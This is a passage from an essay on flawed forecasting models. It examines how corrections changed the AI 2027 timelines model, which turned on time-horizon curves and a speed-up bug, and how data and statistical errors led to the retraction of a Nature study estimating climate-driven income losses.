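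The borrowed method suits the question about aliens better, because the average of a count reveals little about the chance that the count is zero. If a coin toss had decided whether the galaxy would have ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would still be a 50% chance of none. Froolow, however, was averaging probabilities, and the ordinary mean of those is itself the chance of the event.

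Other readers objected to mixing answers from different people. Imagine one respondent who says 10% at every step and another who says 99%. Their own totals are about one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a program picks between them at random for each step, the average falls to 2.6%, because a run of six high answers becomes rare. Froolow checked how much this mattered in the survey:

| | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
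|---|---|---|
| Each person's six answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers from different people mixed | 9.7% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers cut the result by less than half, while the choice of average divided it by six or more.

Froolow replied that the geometric mean of odds has a good record for combining forecasts from different people, and that the essay's main point was to stop relying on any single number. The argument for looking at the spread is sound. If a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, the owner buys insurance. But if the chance is 50% when a particular bad electrician did the wiring and 1% otherwise, the owner should first find out who did it. Similarly, a funder might do well to find out whether the risk is high or low before spending heavily. But the essay opened with the 1.6%, and in this contest the choice of average determined whether the entry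 reached the sponsor's 7% threshold.

Some critics doubted the model's structure, which requires six things to happen in a row. A model with several separate routes to catastrophe would tend to give a higher estimate of the risk. Froolow agreed that this objection needed another essay.

### The AI 2027 model

The second forecast, *AI 2027*, reached a larger audience. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025, and almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years, supported by five research supplements and some code. One supplement forecast when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more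 cheaply. In the story this happens in March 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were later, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2030 for Eli Lifland, who built the forecasting model with Nikola Jurkovic.

The model starts from the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, an independent group that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems, which tend to fail more often on the longer ones. It then fits a curve to the success rates to estimate the task length at which a system succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. (METR later had to correct this fit.) An 80% horizon of one hour means the system completes 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the system takes. In early 2025 METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about twice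 as fast in the most recent year.

The simpler of the project's two models extends this trend. It starts with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a typical doubling time of 4.5 months, and runs until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland estimated that horizon at 10 years, and Jurkovic at 1.5 months. The doubling time stays constant in a little over 40% of the Monte Carlo runs. In about as many, it shrinks by 10% with each doubling, which makes the growth superexponential, or faster than exponential.

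### Infinity in 45 months

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal worked out the consequences of that 10%. As titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, pointed out, the supplement contained almost no equations, only a description. If the first doubling takes T₀, the next takes 0.9T₀, the one after that 0.81T₀, and so on. The time for n doublings is:

t = T₀ (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

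As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings take only T₀/0.1, or 45 months if T₀ is 4.5 months. Solving for n gives the horizon H at time t, in months, from a starting horizon H₀:

H = H₀ (1 − t/45)^−6.58

The exponent is ln 2 / ln 0.9. At 45 months the bracketed term is zero and the horizon is infinite. For later dates the formula gives complex numbers, which are meaningless as horizons.

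H₀ only multiplies the result, so the date of infinity doesn't depend on it at all. The dates just before infinity hardly depend on it either. This table shows the time needed to reach Lifland's threshold of 10 years, taking a working month as 167 hours and leaving out any speed-up from AI research tools:

| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
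| 15 seconds | 100 months | 41 months |
| 15 milliseconds | 145 months | 43 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

An AI with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds, in which light travels less than five metres, could do nothing useful. The accelerating curve would still place it only eight months behind the real systems of 2025.

Peter Johnson, another reader, had found the same thing by running the released code, and reported that the model's results hardly depended on what AI could currently do. Starting the model at 15 nanoseconds moved the median from 2027 to 2035 but left the most likely date in mid-2026. Johnson also explained why so much of the forecast depended on the accelerating runs. If they make up 45% of all runs and finish first, the overall median is the date by which only the fastest 9% of the other runs have finished.

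Lifland first defended the result, arguing that 2027 and 2035 are very different medians, then agreed that the behaviour at very short horizons was probably wrong. The project later argued that nobody should change the starting horizon alone, because if doublings get easier as AI improves, a less capable AI should also have a longer doubling time. With a start of 15 seconds, about six doublings earlier on the same curve, the first doubling would take 8.4 months instead of 4.5, and the horizon would become infinite after 84 months. This is a reasonable reading of the theory, and it would make the forecast respond properly to the evidence. But the published program did not link the starting horizon to the doubling time, so a mistake in measuring the 15-minute starting horizon would have made almost no difference to the accelerating runs.

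The results depended heavily on the 10%. With 5%, the curve reaches infinity after 90 months, and with 20%, after 22.5. The time to a 10-year horizon changes from 37 months to 51 with 5% and to 22 with 20%. The authors had fixed the 10% without any uncertainty, so even a global sensitivity analysis would have missed its influence. Lifland let the percentage vary in an updated version that went online in June 2025.

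### Why growth might speed up

One of the authors' reasons for expecting acceleration was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, the trend must eventually grow faster than any exponential. METR had made the same argument, but titotal thought an infinite horizon sounded like a task that would take a person forever. The two sides were partly using different definitions. The project measures a task's length by how long people take to do it, so an infinite horizon only means that the AI's success rate never falls below 80% on anything people can do.

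On that definition the argument is fairly good, but it does not establish when the curve bends or the 10% figure. Lifland later tried to estimate the bend by comparing the difficulty of doublings at different lengths, without looking at what his answers implied for the formula. Comparing hours with weeks implied that each doubling takes 93% as much progress as the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 70%. He therefore leaned intuitively towards a curve that bends slowly at first and sharply later, but he found no equally simple formula that fitted this intuition better.

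Another of the original arguments was backwards. The authors had taken it as a further sign of acceleration that companies now release models sooner after training them, with a gap of about seven months for GPT-4 and one month for Grok 3. But a shrinking gap makes progress look faster than it was when measured by release dates. If two models came out 24 months apart and the gap fell from seven months to one, the companies finished training them 30 months apart. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

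### Running the model backwards

The model also allowed for AI speeding up AI research before the superhuman coder arrives. The forecasters thought that AI already made research on algorithms about 1.1 times as fast, and Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Between these two values, the code multiplied the speed-up by the same factor for each equal step towards the superhuman coder, so halfway there it was √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06.

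titotal tested this formula with a *backcast*, which means running a forecasting model backwards to see whether it matches what has already happened. The result implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate, in the same supplement, was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. Further back, the formula gave speed-ups below 1, as if AI tools had once slowed researchers down.

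In its long reply, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the group acknowledged a bug. Lifland had meant to apply the constant factor to the speed-up minus 1, which runs from 0.1 to 7.5, and then add the 1 back. The two versions differ most in the middle:

| Position between 2025 and the superhuman coder | Speed-up in the published code | Speed-up Lifland intended |
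|---|---|---|
| Halfway back in the other direction | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| A tenth of the way back | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| 2025 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Halfway there | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| Superhuman coder | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The released code supports Lifland's account, because it stores these inputs with the 1 already subtracted. Testing the formula only at its two ends would not have revealed the error. Correcting the error made the median forecast for the arrival of the superhuman coder nine months later.

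The correction also made the accelerating curve fit METR's past measurements much better and the constant curve fit them worse. Before it, the accelerating curve had fitted badly and the constant one fairly well. The authors said that the good fit was largely luck, since they had not run a backcast before publishing, and that they would have caught the bug if they had.

They also warned against trusting backcasts too much, because METR's series has few points and combines three sets of tasks. titotal's own work supports that warning. titotal fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to the data and could see almost no difference between them for past dates. By 2030, however, one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. Backcasting could not show which curve was better, although it can expose a broken formula.

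### A fit the code never used

The authors preferred their second model, "benchmarks and gaps". Its first step was to predict when AI would match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR. The supplement showed an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, but titotal found that the code never used it. Instead, each forecaster had entered a range of dates.

| Source of the date | 80% range |
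|---|---|
| Curve fitted to the scores | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Jurkovic's input | August 2025 to November 2026 |
| Lifland's input | September 2025 to January 2031 |

This resembles what Keepin found in the IIASA energy models, where judgements that had been entered as data carried through to the results. The authors replied that the fit had informed their judgement, that the supplement gave a reason for departing from it, and that two forecasters could hardly have reached different dates if both had used the curve directly. They conceded that the text was unclear and that the RE-Bench step served little purpose. They had been short of time, and dropped the step from the next model.

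titotal made a mistake here too. The first version of the critique said the supplement had left the forecasters' dates out of its write-up and called this a falsehood. The dates were in a table in the section on RE-Bench, and titotal had looked only at the summary further on. titotal corrected the passage and apologised, but still thought the text implied that the fitted curve fed into the simulation.

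The fitted S-shaped curve also needed an assumed ceiling, because the early scores hardly constrain where it levels off. The authors set the ceiling at 2.0, above their estimate of 1.5 for the best human. They reported that changing the ceiling made little difference, having tried values from 1.75 to 2.25. All of these are above 1.5, so the curve always reaches the best human's score, which it would never do with a ceiling of 1.4. The authors have since added the words "within this range" to their statement that the ceiling made little difference.

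titotal also noticed that the program seemed to start each simulation on the day someone ran it. If so, the same inputs could give a different forecast a week later, which is a nuisance for anyone trying to reproduce a published figure.

### The graph on the website

The best-known picture of the forecast was a graph of time horizons rising steeply towards 2027. In its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. titotal asked about this and learned that the model had not produced the curve. Lifland had drawn it separately to give a rough idea of the story's path. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote the story's text, had meanwhile compared new AI systems with the curve and told readers that the results fitted their prediction, though Kokotajlo added that it was much too early to tell.

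While preparing their reply, the authors found that the curve did not match its caption either. The code had made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon. They apologised, but pointed out that the graph had understated their case. A typical run of the real model that ended in March 2027 had lower horizons in 2025 than the drawn curve, so the new systems would have looked further ahead of schedule against that run.

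That is true, and it makes deliberate exaggeration unlikely. But readers were judging the forecast by how well new points fit a line that came from a different calculation. Lifland had planned to replace the line with a real run but ran out of time.

### Six curves through the same points

Even a program without bugs would have left the choice of curve open. titotal drew six that someone could defend with a plausible story about which data to trust, and read off when each would reach the two forecasters' thresholds:

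| Assumption | Horizon of 1.5 months | Horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% faster than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve, with research speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast doubling of 2024 and 2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| A gentler acceleration fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| The average doubling since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
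| Progress levels off | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these. The second row uses the published speed-up formula, bug included. Mid-2026 passed without a superhuman coder, which counts against the first row and against the second if Jurkovic's threshold is right.

METR had only 11 data points, and titotal counted nine parameters in the full version of the simpler model. The forecasters replied that if they left a factor out, they would have to adjust for it by intuition afterwards, which is harder for others to inspect. They liked titotal's section on the six curves and said it would have suited their own blog. That section also undermines the idea that Monte Carlo simulation had captured the uncertainty, since the program mostly varied the inputs to a few curves the forecasters had already chosen.

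### What the corrections changed

The AI Futures Project had offered to pay for corrections, and it gave Johnson and titotal $500 each. It then reran the simpler model, using Lifland's inputs, with every fix that the two had prompted and a few small ones of its own:

| | Original model | After all the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival of a superhuman coder | August 2027 | November 2029 |
| Chance of arrival by the end of 2027 | About 55% | About 30% |

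The median moved by 27 months, nine of them because of the speed-up bug. The authors disagreed with most of titotal's critique and denied that the model was "bad". They said errors of this size were normal in a young field. Among their examples was an earlier model by Tom Davidson, where correcting some key inputs had moved the median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

Twenty-seven months is longer than the time between the story's publication and its superhuman coder, so the corrected model gave much weaker support for March 2027 as a typical date. But the authors claimed that 2027 was plausible, and a 30% chance is still high enough to plan for. They have since added a note to the website saying that they don't know when AGI will arrive and that their medians were later than 2027.

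### A flawed model or none

Most of the factual disputes ended in agreement, leaving a disagreement about what such a model is good for. titotal wrote that in physics, a model needs a strong theoretical basis or a good match with data before anyone acts on it, and that this one had neither. titotal did not object to rough models as an exercise, but was alarmed that people were basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models" that looked like rigorous research. titotal offered no alternative forecast and recommended plans that hold up whatever happens.

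The authors replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to pay a lot now for a career that lasts decades, and ignoring AI in that decision amounts to assuming that it will arrive late or change little. They argued that the only alternative to a model is intuition, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". They compared their work to war games about Taiwan, which nobody expects to predict the course of a war.

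When the two models gave August 2027 and December 2028, Lifland put his overall median at 2030, partly because he expected errors that nobody had found yet. The corrected version of the first model gave November 2029, so his allowance for unknown mistakes was about right, judged by his own later work. This is some evidence for combining a model with judgement, as the authors recommend, but it also means that readers who took the model's output at face value were worse informed than those who asked Lifland.

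Publishing the model let readers find the speed-up bug and the fixed 10%, which they could not have done if Lifland had only announced a date. But equations and code also make a guess look more solid than it is, particularly to people who will never open them. The authors say that their story went viral and the model did not. That is probably true, but the story's readers saw the graph and heard that detailed research supported it.

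Johnson had asked for less than a physicist's standard of proof. He didn't object to publishing such models, but he wanted the authors to put the assumptions that dominate the answer first and show what happens when each one changes. Lifland answered that a more rigorous version would have taken much longer and would probably have led to similar conclusions. That may be true of a full rebuild, but the program had only about 300 lines, and a table of medians with the 10% set to 0, 5 and 20 would have taken an afternoon at most. Readers would have learned more from that table than from the published ranges.

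### The December 2025 model

The group released a replacement at the end of 2025. Its simulations start in 2012, so every run includes a backcast, and visitors to a website can change the inputs themselves. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model's accelerating curve had reached a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model gave December 2031. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks the five years down roughly as follows:

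| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of the inputs, mainly for growth in time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The bug that titotal's backcast exposed is in the second row and accounts for at most one of those two years. Much of the rest of that row comes from an assumption the forecasters had not noticed they were making, that software improvements never get harder to find. The last row covers another of Johnson's complaints, that the old model omitted the chips needed to run experiments. Questions about what the model left out changed the forecast more than finding the bugs did, though finding the bugs was also useful.

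The choice of curve still matters in the new model. With Kokotajlo's inputs, replacing the accelerating curve with a plain exponential delays the predicted automation of coding by five years, to 2034. If horizons instead keep doubling every four months, as they had recently, the date with a plain exponential is 2030.

The new model also has a new milestone, the *automated coder*. An AI counts as one when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Their timelines had lengthened in 2025 mainly because of changes to the model, but were now shortening as new evidence came in.

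### Three methods and a faster world

By the middle of 2026, the AI Futures Project had grown uneasy about relying on time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Its next update added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on the revenue of AI companies and one on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

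The simplest version of the uplift method can be done on a pocket calculator. It assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months

That gives a date in the first half of 2028. Changing one input at a time shows where the doubt lies:

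| Change | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Present uplift of 4, as in a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as a lower bound | 44 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift of 32 needed for an automated coder | 25 |

Lifland's and Jurkovic's values for the threshold differed by a factor of 80 in the old model, but the threshold now has little effect on the result. The weakest input is the present uplift, because it comes largely from engineers' opinions of how much faster they work. The group suspects that Anthropic's staff overestimate it.

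All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than a match between Sentry and NEODyS, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method. They acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he settled on his own inputs for it.

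The authors have also been comparing events with their 2025 story, *AI 2027*. They estimated that by mid-2026 AI had progressed at about 70% to 90% of the story's pace. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Both dates imply that the automated coder arrives around the end of 2026 in the story, a few months before the superhuman coder. Some of the story's other predictions were less accurate. As far as the authors knew, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, and a survey they used to track public attention to AI showed no increase. The authors graded their own predictions, but had written them in enough detail for others to check.

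It will be harder to agree on how accurate the forecasts finally were. Their milestone has changed from a superhuman coder to an automated coder, which is somewhat easier to achieve. In 2026 the forecasters also realised that they had never agreed on whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Some had assumed they did, and others had assumed they didn't. They decided that future forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible. If the automated coder arrives late, the forecasters and their critics will have to agree on whether anyone slowed AI down before they can judge the forecast.

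## 2012 to 2025: Errors in climate damage estimates

People who relied on the *AI 2027* model mostly used it to make their own plans, whereas estimates of climate damage go directly into official calculations. US agencies have used the social cost of carbon, an output of Nordhaus's DICE model, to judge whether a regulation is worth its cost. Central banks have used projected losses to test how well commercial banks would cope with a warmer world. In 2012 and 2025, outsiders working with the modellers' code found faults in estimates that officials were already using.

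### A farm equation in the FUND model

In 2009 the US government set out to agree on one social cost of carbon for all its agencies. The official figure of $21 a ton was an equally weighted average of estimates from three models: DICE, PAGE (the model behind the Stern Review) and FUND, developed by the economists Richard Tol and David Anthoff. FUND's central estimate was only $6, according to Ackerman and Munitz (2011) in *Climate damages in the FUND model*, a working paper they later revised for *Ecological Economics*. Without FUND, the average would have been about $28.50.

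Ackerman and Munitz (2012), in *Climate damages in the FUND model*, added switches to FUND's code that turned individual features on and off, to find out why its estimate was so low. This let them split the total into 15 damage categories. In the model, farming had a net benefit from climate change, mainly because extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow, and this benefit cancelled most of the damage elsewhere. Sea-level rise, storms, disease, extinctions and forced migration together came to $4 a ton, according to a post for the Center for Progressive Reform. FUND by definition left out catastrophes such as the collapse of ice sheets.

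The same post described an algebra mistake in the farm equation, which could come very close to dividing by zero. The equation assumes that there is a best temperature for farming. A simplified version shows what goes wrong. Suppose that the effect of warming on farm output follows a parabola that starts at zero, peaks at the best temperature, B, and passes through a benchmark of +1% at 3.2°C of warming. At a warming of T degrees, the effect in per cent is:

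(T² − 2BT) / (10.24 − 6.4B)

If B is 1.6, the bottom of the fraction is zero. A parabola is symmetrical about its peak, so one that peaks at 1.6°C has to be back at zero by 3.2°C and can't also be at 1% there. When B is close to 1.6, the curve can meet both conditions only by becoming absurdly steep:

| Assumed best warming for farms (B) | Change in farm output at 2°C of warming |
|---|---|
| 3.0°C | +0.9% |
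| 1.7°C | +4.4% |
| 1.61°C | +38% |
| 1.59°C | −37% |
| 1.0°C | 0 |

A single run with a sensible value of B doesn't reveal this problem. A Monte Carlo simulation that draws B from a bell curve will almost never hit 1.6 exactly, but it will sometimes come close, and those few draws can dominate the average. For this kind of fraction, the average doesn't settle down even with more draws. The range of values for B was also strange. Grist reported that the model allowed an ideal farm temperature 17°C above historical levels.

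The algebra shows that the equation could fail, but not how much it had distorted the $6 estimate. Ackerman and Munitz's other main complaint, that FUND relied on outdated research that exaggerated the benefits to farming, didn't depend on the algebra.

Anthoff and Tol published a response in the same journal, and Tol asked for a retraction or correction, which the journal refused. According to Ackerman's *The Tol controversy*, Tol also wrote to Ackerman's employer and publishers, accusing him of libel. Dozens of economists, including Nordhaus, signed a statement that the article was a legitimate contribution. Ackerman and Munitz published a second critique in 2016. In his reply, *Debating climate economics*, Tol accused them of revisiting "their old mistakes" but ended with a few improvements to FUND that their criticism had prompted.

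A committee of the National Academies later reviewed the damage equations in all three official models and recommended a new set. In 2023 the EPA switched to newer models for its own estimates and published the code. Its central figure was $190 a ton. President Trump disbanded the group responsible for the government-wide figure in January 2025.

### Nineteen per cent by mid-century

FUND adds up separate equations for farming, heating, sea level and so on. Another approach is to look at how economies responded to past weather and project the pattern forward. In April 2024 *Nature* published the best-known recent attempt, *The economic commitment of climate change*, by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany. The paper used records from more than 1,600 regions over 40 years.

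They first used regression to find the weights that best related each region's yearly economic growth to changes in its temperature, rainfall, day-to-day variability and extremes, in the same year and in earlier years. If, for example, an extra degree lowers growth by 0.5 percentage points in the same year, 0.3 the next year and 0.2 the year after, the region ends up about 1% poorer than it would have been. They then applied these weights to each region's projected weather and added up the losses relative to an economy without further climate change.

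The result was a 19% loss of income within 26 years, with a likely range of 11% to 29%, whatever happens to emissions in the meantime. This amounted to $38 trillion a year, about six times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C.

The 19% was an average of the regions' percentage losses, weighted by population, as PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) explains. Many news reports wrongly described it as a share of world output. Suppose two regions have equal populations. The rich one produces 90 units and loses 10%, and the poor one produces 10 units and loses 30%. The population-weighted average loss is 20%, but total output falls by only 12%.

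The result also depends on how long each shock lasts. A single 1% loss leaves income 1% lower after 26 years, while a new 1% loss every year leaves it 23% lower. Kotz and colleagues tried to measure the duration by testing the effects of earlier years' weather, which improved on assuming one extreme or the other.

*Nature*'s reviewers had noticed how large the estimated losses were. According to *This climate study made a big error*, a Washington Post report reprinted by the Daily Herald, one reviewer wrote, "I have a hard time in believing the results," but later approved the paper. The first published correction, *Author Correction* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, June 2024), fixed tables in which every second row gave decimals instead of percentage points. This error did not affect the results.

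### Dropping one country at a time

In August 2025, *Nature* published a critique by Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025), in *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change*. They had used a *leave-one-out test*, which repeats an analysis with one part of the data missing each time. The regions belonged to roughly 80 countries, so the test took roughly 80 runs. Removing a country usually made only a slight difference. Removing Uzbekistan cut the projected loss by about two thirds:

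| Data used | Loss by 2050 | Loss by 2100 with high emissions |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 19% | 62% |
| All except Uzbekistan | 6% | 23% |

According to the figures for Uzbekistan, the economy had supposedly shrunk by almost 90% in 2000, and some regions had grown by more than 90% in 2010. World Bank figures showed no such collapse, and growth of at most 7.7% a year.

Extreme values have a lot of influence on a regression. Suppose there are 100 observations, half from years that were half a degree warmer than usual and half from years that were half a degree cooler, and that growth falls by exactly one percentage point per degree of warming. If one warm-year figure is wrongly recorded as −90%, the estimated effect changes from −1 to −2.8 percentage points per degree. If one cool-year figure is also wrongly recorded as +90%, the estimate becomes −4.6, more than four times the true effect.

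A currency conversion error explains the collapse in Uzbekistan's figures in 2000, but not the jumps in 2010. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) says that the 1995 to 1999 data came from United Nations reports, and that someone had converted them into local currency at the market exchange rate. The conversion should have used purchasing power parity, which allows for differences in prices between countries. With invented numbers, an income of $2,000 is 20,000 units at a parity rate of 10 units to the dollar, but 200,000 at a market rate of 100. If the national statistics office then correctly reports 20,800 for the next year, the economy seems to have shrunk by 90% when it grew by 4%.

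Bearpark and colleagues dropped whole countries, which mattered because one mistaken conversion had affected many Uzbek regions at once. Dropping a single region would have left the others in place with the same false collapse. A leave-one-out test should remove together all the data that might share an error. The test only shows where to look, because it can miss two errors that hide each other, and a result that depends on one country isn't necessarily wrong, since that country may have had unusual weather. But it takes little effort and would have helped with other estimates. For example, dropping New Zealand from Reinhart and Rogoff's seven high-debt countries raises the group's average growth from −0.1% to about 1.2%.

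### Regions that rise and fall together

Christof Schötz, who works at the Technical University of Munich and at PIK itself, used the study's public data and code to find a different fault. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, argued that dividing each country into about 20 regions had increased the study's data far more than its information. A recession or a change of government usually affects all of a country's regions, so they aren't 20 separate tests of the weather's effects.

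He measured this with the residuals, the part of each region's growth that the regression leaves unexplained. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement, the average correlation between regions of the same country was 0.65. If 20 such regions also had identical weather, they would be worth this many independent observations:

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.65) ≈ 1.5

If weather were the same across all regions of a country, the true margin of error would be about 3.7 times as wide as one calculated by treating the regions as independent. Weather varies within countries, so the real loss of information is smaller, but still large. Kotz and colleagues had allowed for correlation between different years in the same region, where Schötz found almost none, but ignored correlation between regions.

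When he corrected this, the results were no longer statistically significant. The date from which the effects of high and low emissions could be told apart moved from 2049 to after 2100. Average temperature, the most important input, had no significant effect in any year. These data are consistent with both a large loss and none, so they don't show that warming is harmless.

His corrected tests also favoured a model that included fewer earlier years. Hopper, an economist at the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for American banks, reached a similar view through a different argument, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*. Hopper objected that the study added up the effects of many past years without making the older ones fade. If each of ten years contributes a loss of 0.3%, the total is about 3%, but if only the first two effects are real, it is 0.6%.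 Banks would prefer lower loss estimates, but anyone with the code can test the objection.

### The revision and the retraction

Kotz and colleagues published a revised analysis on the same day as the first critique. They corrected the Uzbek data and removed growth figures calculated by comparing one data source with another. They also added a term that allows each region's underlying growth trend to curve over time, and accounted for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart.

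| | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Average income loss by mid-century | 19% | 17% |
| Likely range | 11% to 29% | 6% to 31% |
| Yearly loss | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Damage compared with the cost of limiting warming to 2°C | 6 times | 5 times |

Leonie Wenz, a co-author, said the main conclusions held. Solomon Hsiang of Stanford University, one of the critics, objected to "changing the setup of an experiment to get the answer you want". PIK replied that every change responded to a point the critics had raised.

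Removing false growth figures was right, and allowing a curved trend is a reasonable way to avoid mistaking slow economic changes for effects of the weather. But the researchers chose the new controls after they knew that the old method, without Uzbekistan, gave 6%. Pielke (2025) reports in *Too Big to Fail* that correcting the Uzbek data also cut the projected loss for 2100 by about two thirds. If the same is true for 2050, the changes of method nearly tripled the corrected estimate, returning it almost to its original level. Readers can't see this increase in PIK's summary, which gives only the combined effect of the new data and controls.

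PIK also reported that the revised estimate without Uzbekistan fell within the main range of uncertainty. That is weak reassurance, because a range of 6% to 31% extends down to the critics' figure. If "likely" means a two in three chance, as it usually does in climate science, and the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve, the 95% range runs from a gain of about 8% to a loss of about 43%, so even the revision doesn't exclude zero by the usual standard.

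The range may still be too narrow. The authors chose 500 km because they found that correlations faded with distance. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the correlations came from regions sharing an economy, whatever the distance between them. His measurements from the original model support him:

| Pairs of regions | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same country, less than 1,000 km apart | 0.65 |
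| Same country, more than 1,000 km apart | 0.66 |
| Different countries, less than 1,000 km apart | 0.17 |
| Different countries, more than 1,000 km apart | −0.02 |

Within one country, correlation doesn't fade with distance. It seems to fade overall because distant regions are more often in different countries. PIK (2025) told Retraction Watch that the revision also showed the range with whole countries grouped together, as Schötz had suggested, but the published headline range used 500 km.

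*Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they and the institute took full responsibility and thanked all four critics by name. The authors planned to submit a new version for peer review. In April 2026 the institute's catalogue still listed the paper as retracted, with no replacement.

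The EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school, thought most journals would have settled for a correction, and said its own estimates, from different data, were of the same order of magnitude. *Climate damage projections beyond annual temperature*, by another team, also included rainfall and extremes, and found a smaller loss of 10% of output at 3°C of warming. Bearpark and colleagues noted that without Uzbekistan the results agreed with earlier research. Some of that research was Hsiang's, so he wasn't a neutral judge of which result looked normal, but anyone can rerun the analysis without Uzbekistan.

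The critics did not find the lower figure comforting. Hsiang said that for a decade most people had considered a 20% loss by 2100 "an insanely large number", as quoted in Slashdot's *Top Journal Retracts Study Predicting Catastrophic Climate Toll*. The finding that damage exceeds the cost of cutting emissions might also hold. If the damage shrinks in proportion from 19% to 6%, it is still nearly twice that cost. Schötz's criticism is a more serious problem for this finding because it concerns whether the method can detect damage at all.

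In *A $28 Trillion Mistake*, Pielke (2026) used released data and code to rerun the calculations in two papers on the economic cost of heatwaves, one of which assigned $28 trillion of losses to 111 fossil fuel companies. Pielke, a long-standing critic of such research, alleges major errors in both papers and wants journals to retract them. He has published his own code so others can check his work.

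### Who had used the figure

By the time of the retraction, other researchers had cited the paper 168 times, and its estimate had spread beyond journals. The Daily Herald report says that the US government and the World Bank had used the analysis in financial planning. The conservative blog Legal Insurrection (2025) noted that the Congressional Budget Office had mentioned it in a report on climate risks and that the OECD had cited it. *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2024) said that the world economy was "on track to an income reduction of 11–29% by 2050". It left out the word "likely" and so presented a range that had a fair chance of being wrong as a plain prediction.

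The study's most consequential user was the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors whose scenarios help banks and their regulators estimate losses from climate change. In November 2024 the network adopted the study's damage function, the formula that converts warming into lost output, for Phase V, the fifth version of its long-term scenarios. The previous formula came from a 2020 model by Kalkuhl and Wenz, as ABN AMRO's *New NGFS scenarios* explains, so Wenz had helped to write both formulas. PIK was also one of the research institutes that built the scenarios, as was IIASA, whose energy scenarios Keepin had criticised four decades earlier.

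After the critiques appeared, the NGFS told users that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". This repeated the authors' view before anyone had reviewed the revision. That November, *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V* (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025) dropped the phrase and listed which outputs depended on the study. These were losses from physical damage and scenarios that combined them with the costs of climate policy. Projections of policy costs alone and the short-term scenarios did not depend on it. A bank could therefore work out which of its figures were in doubt. After the Lewis review, by contrast, American regulators had to search their past licensing decisions to find where they had relied on WASH-1400.

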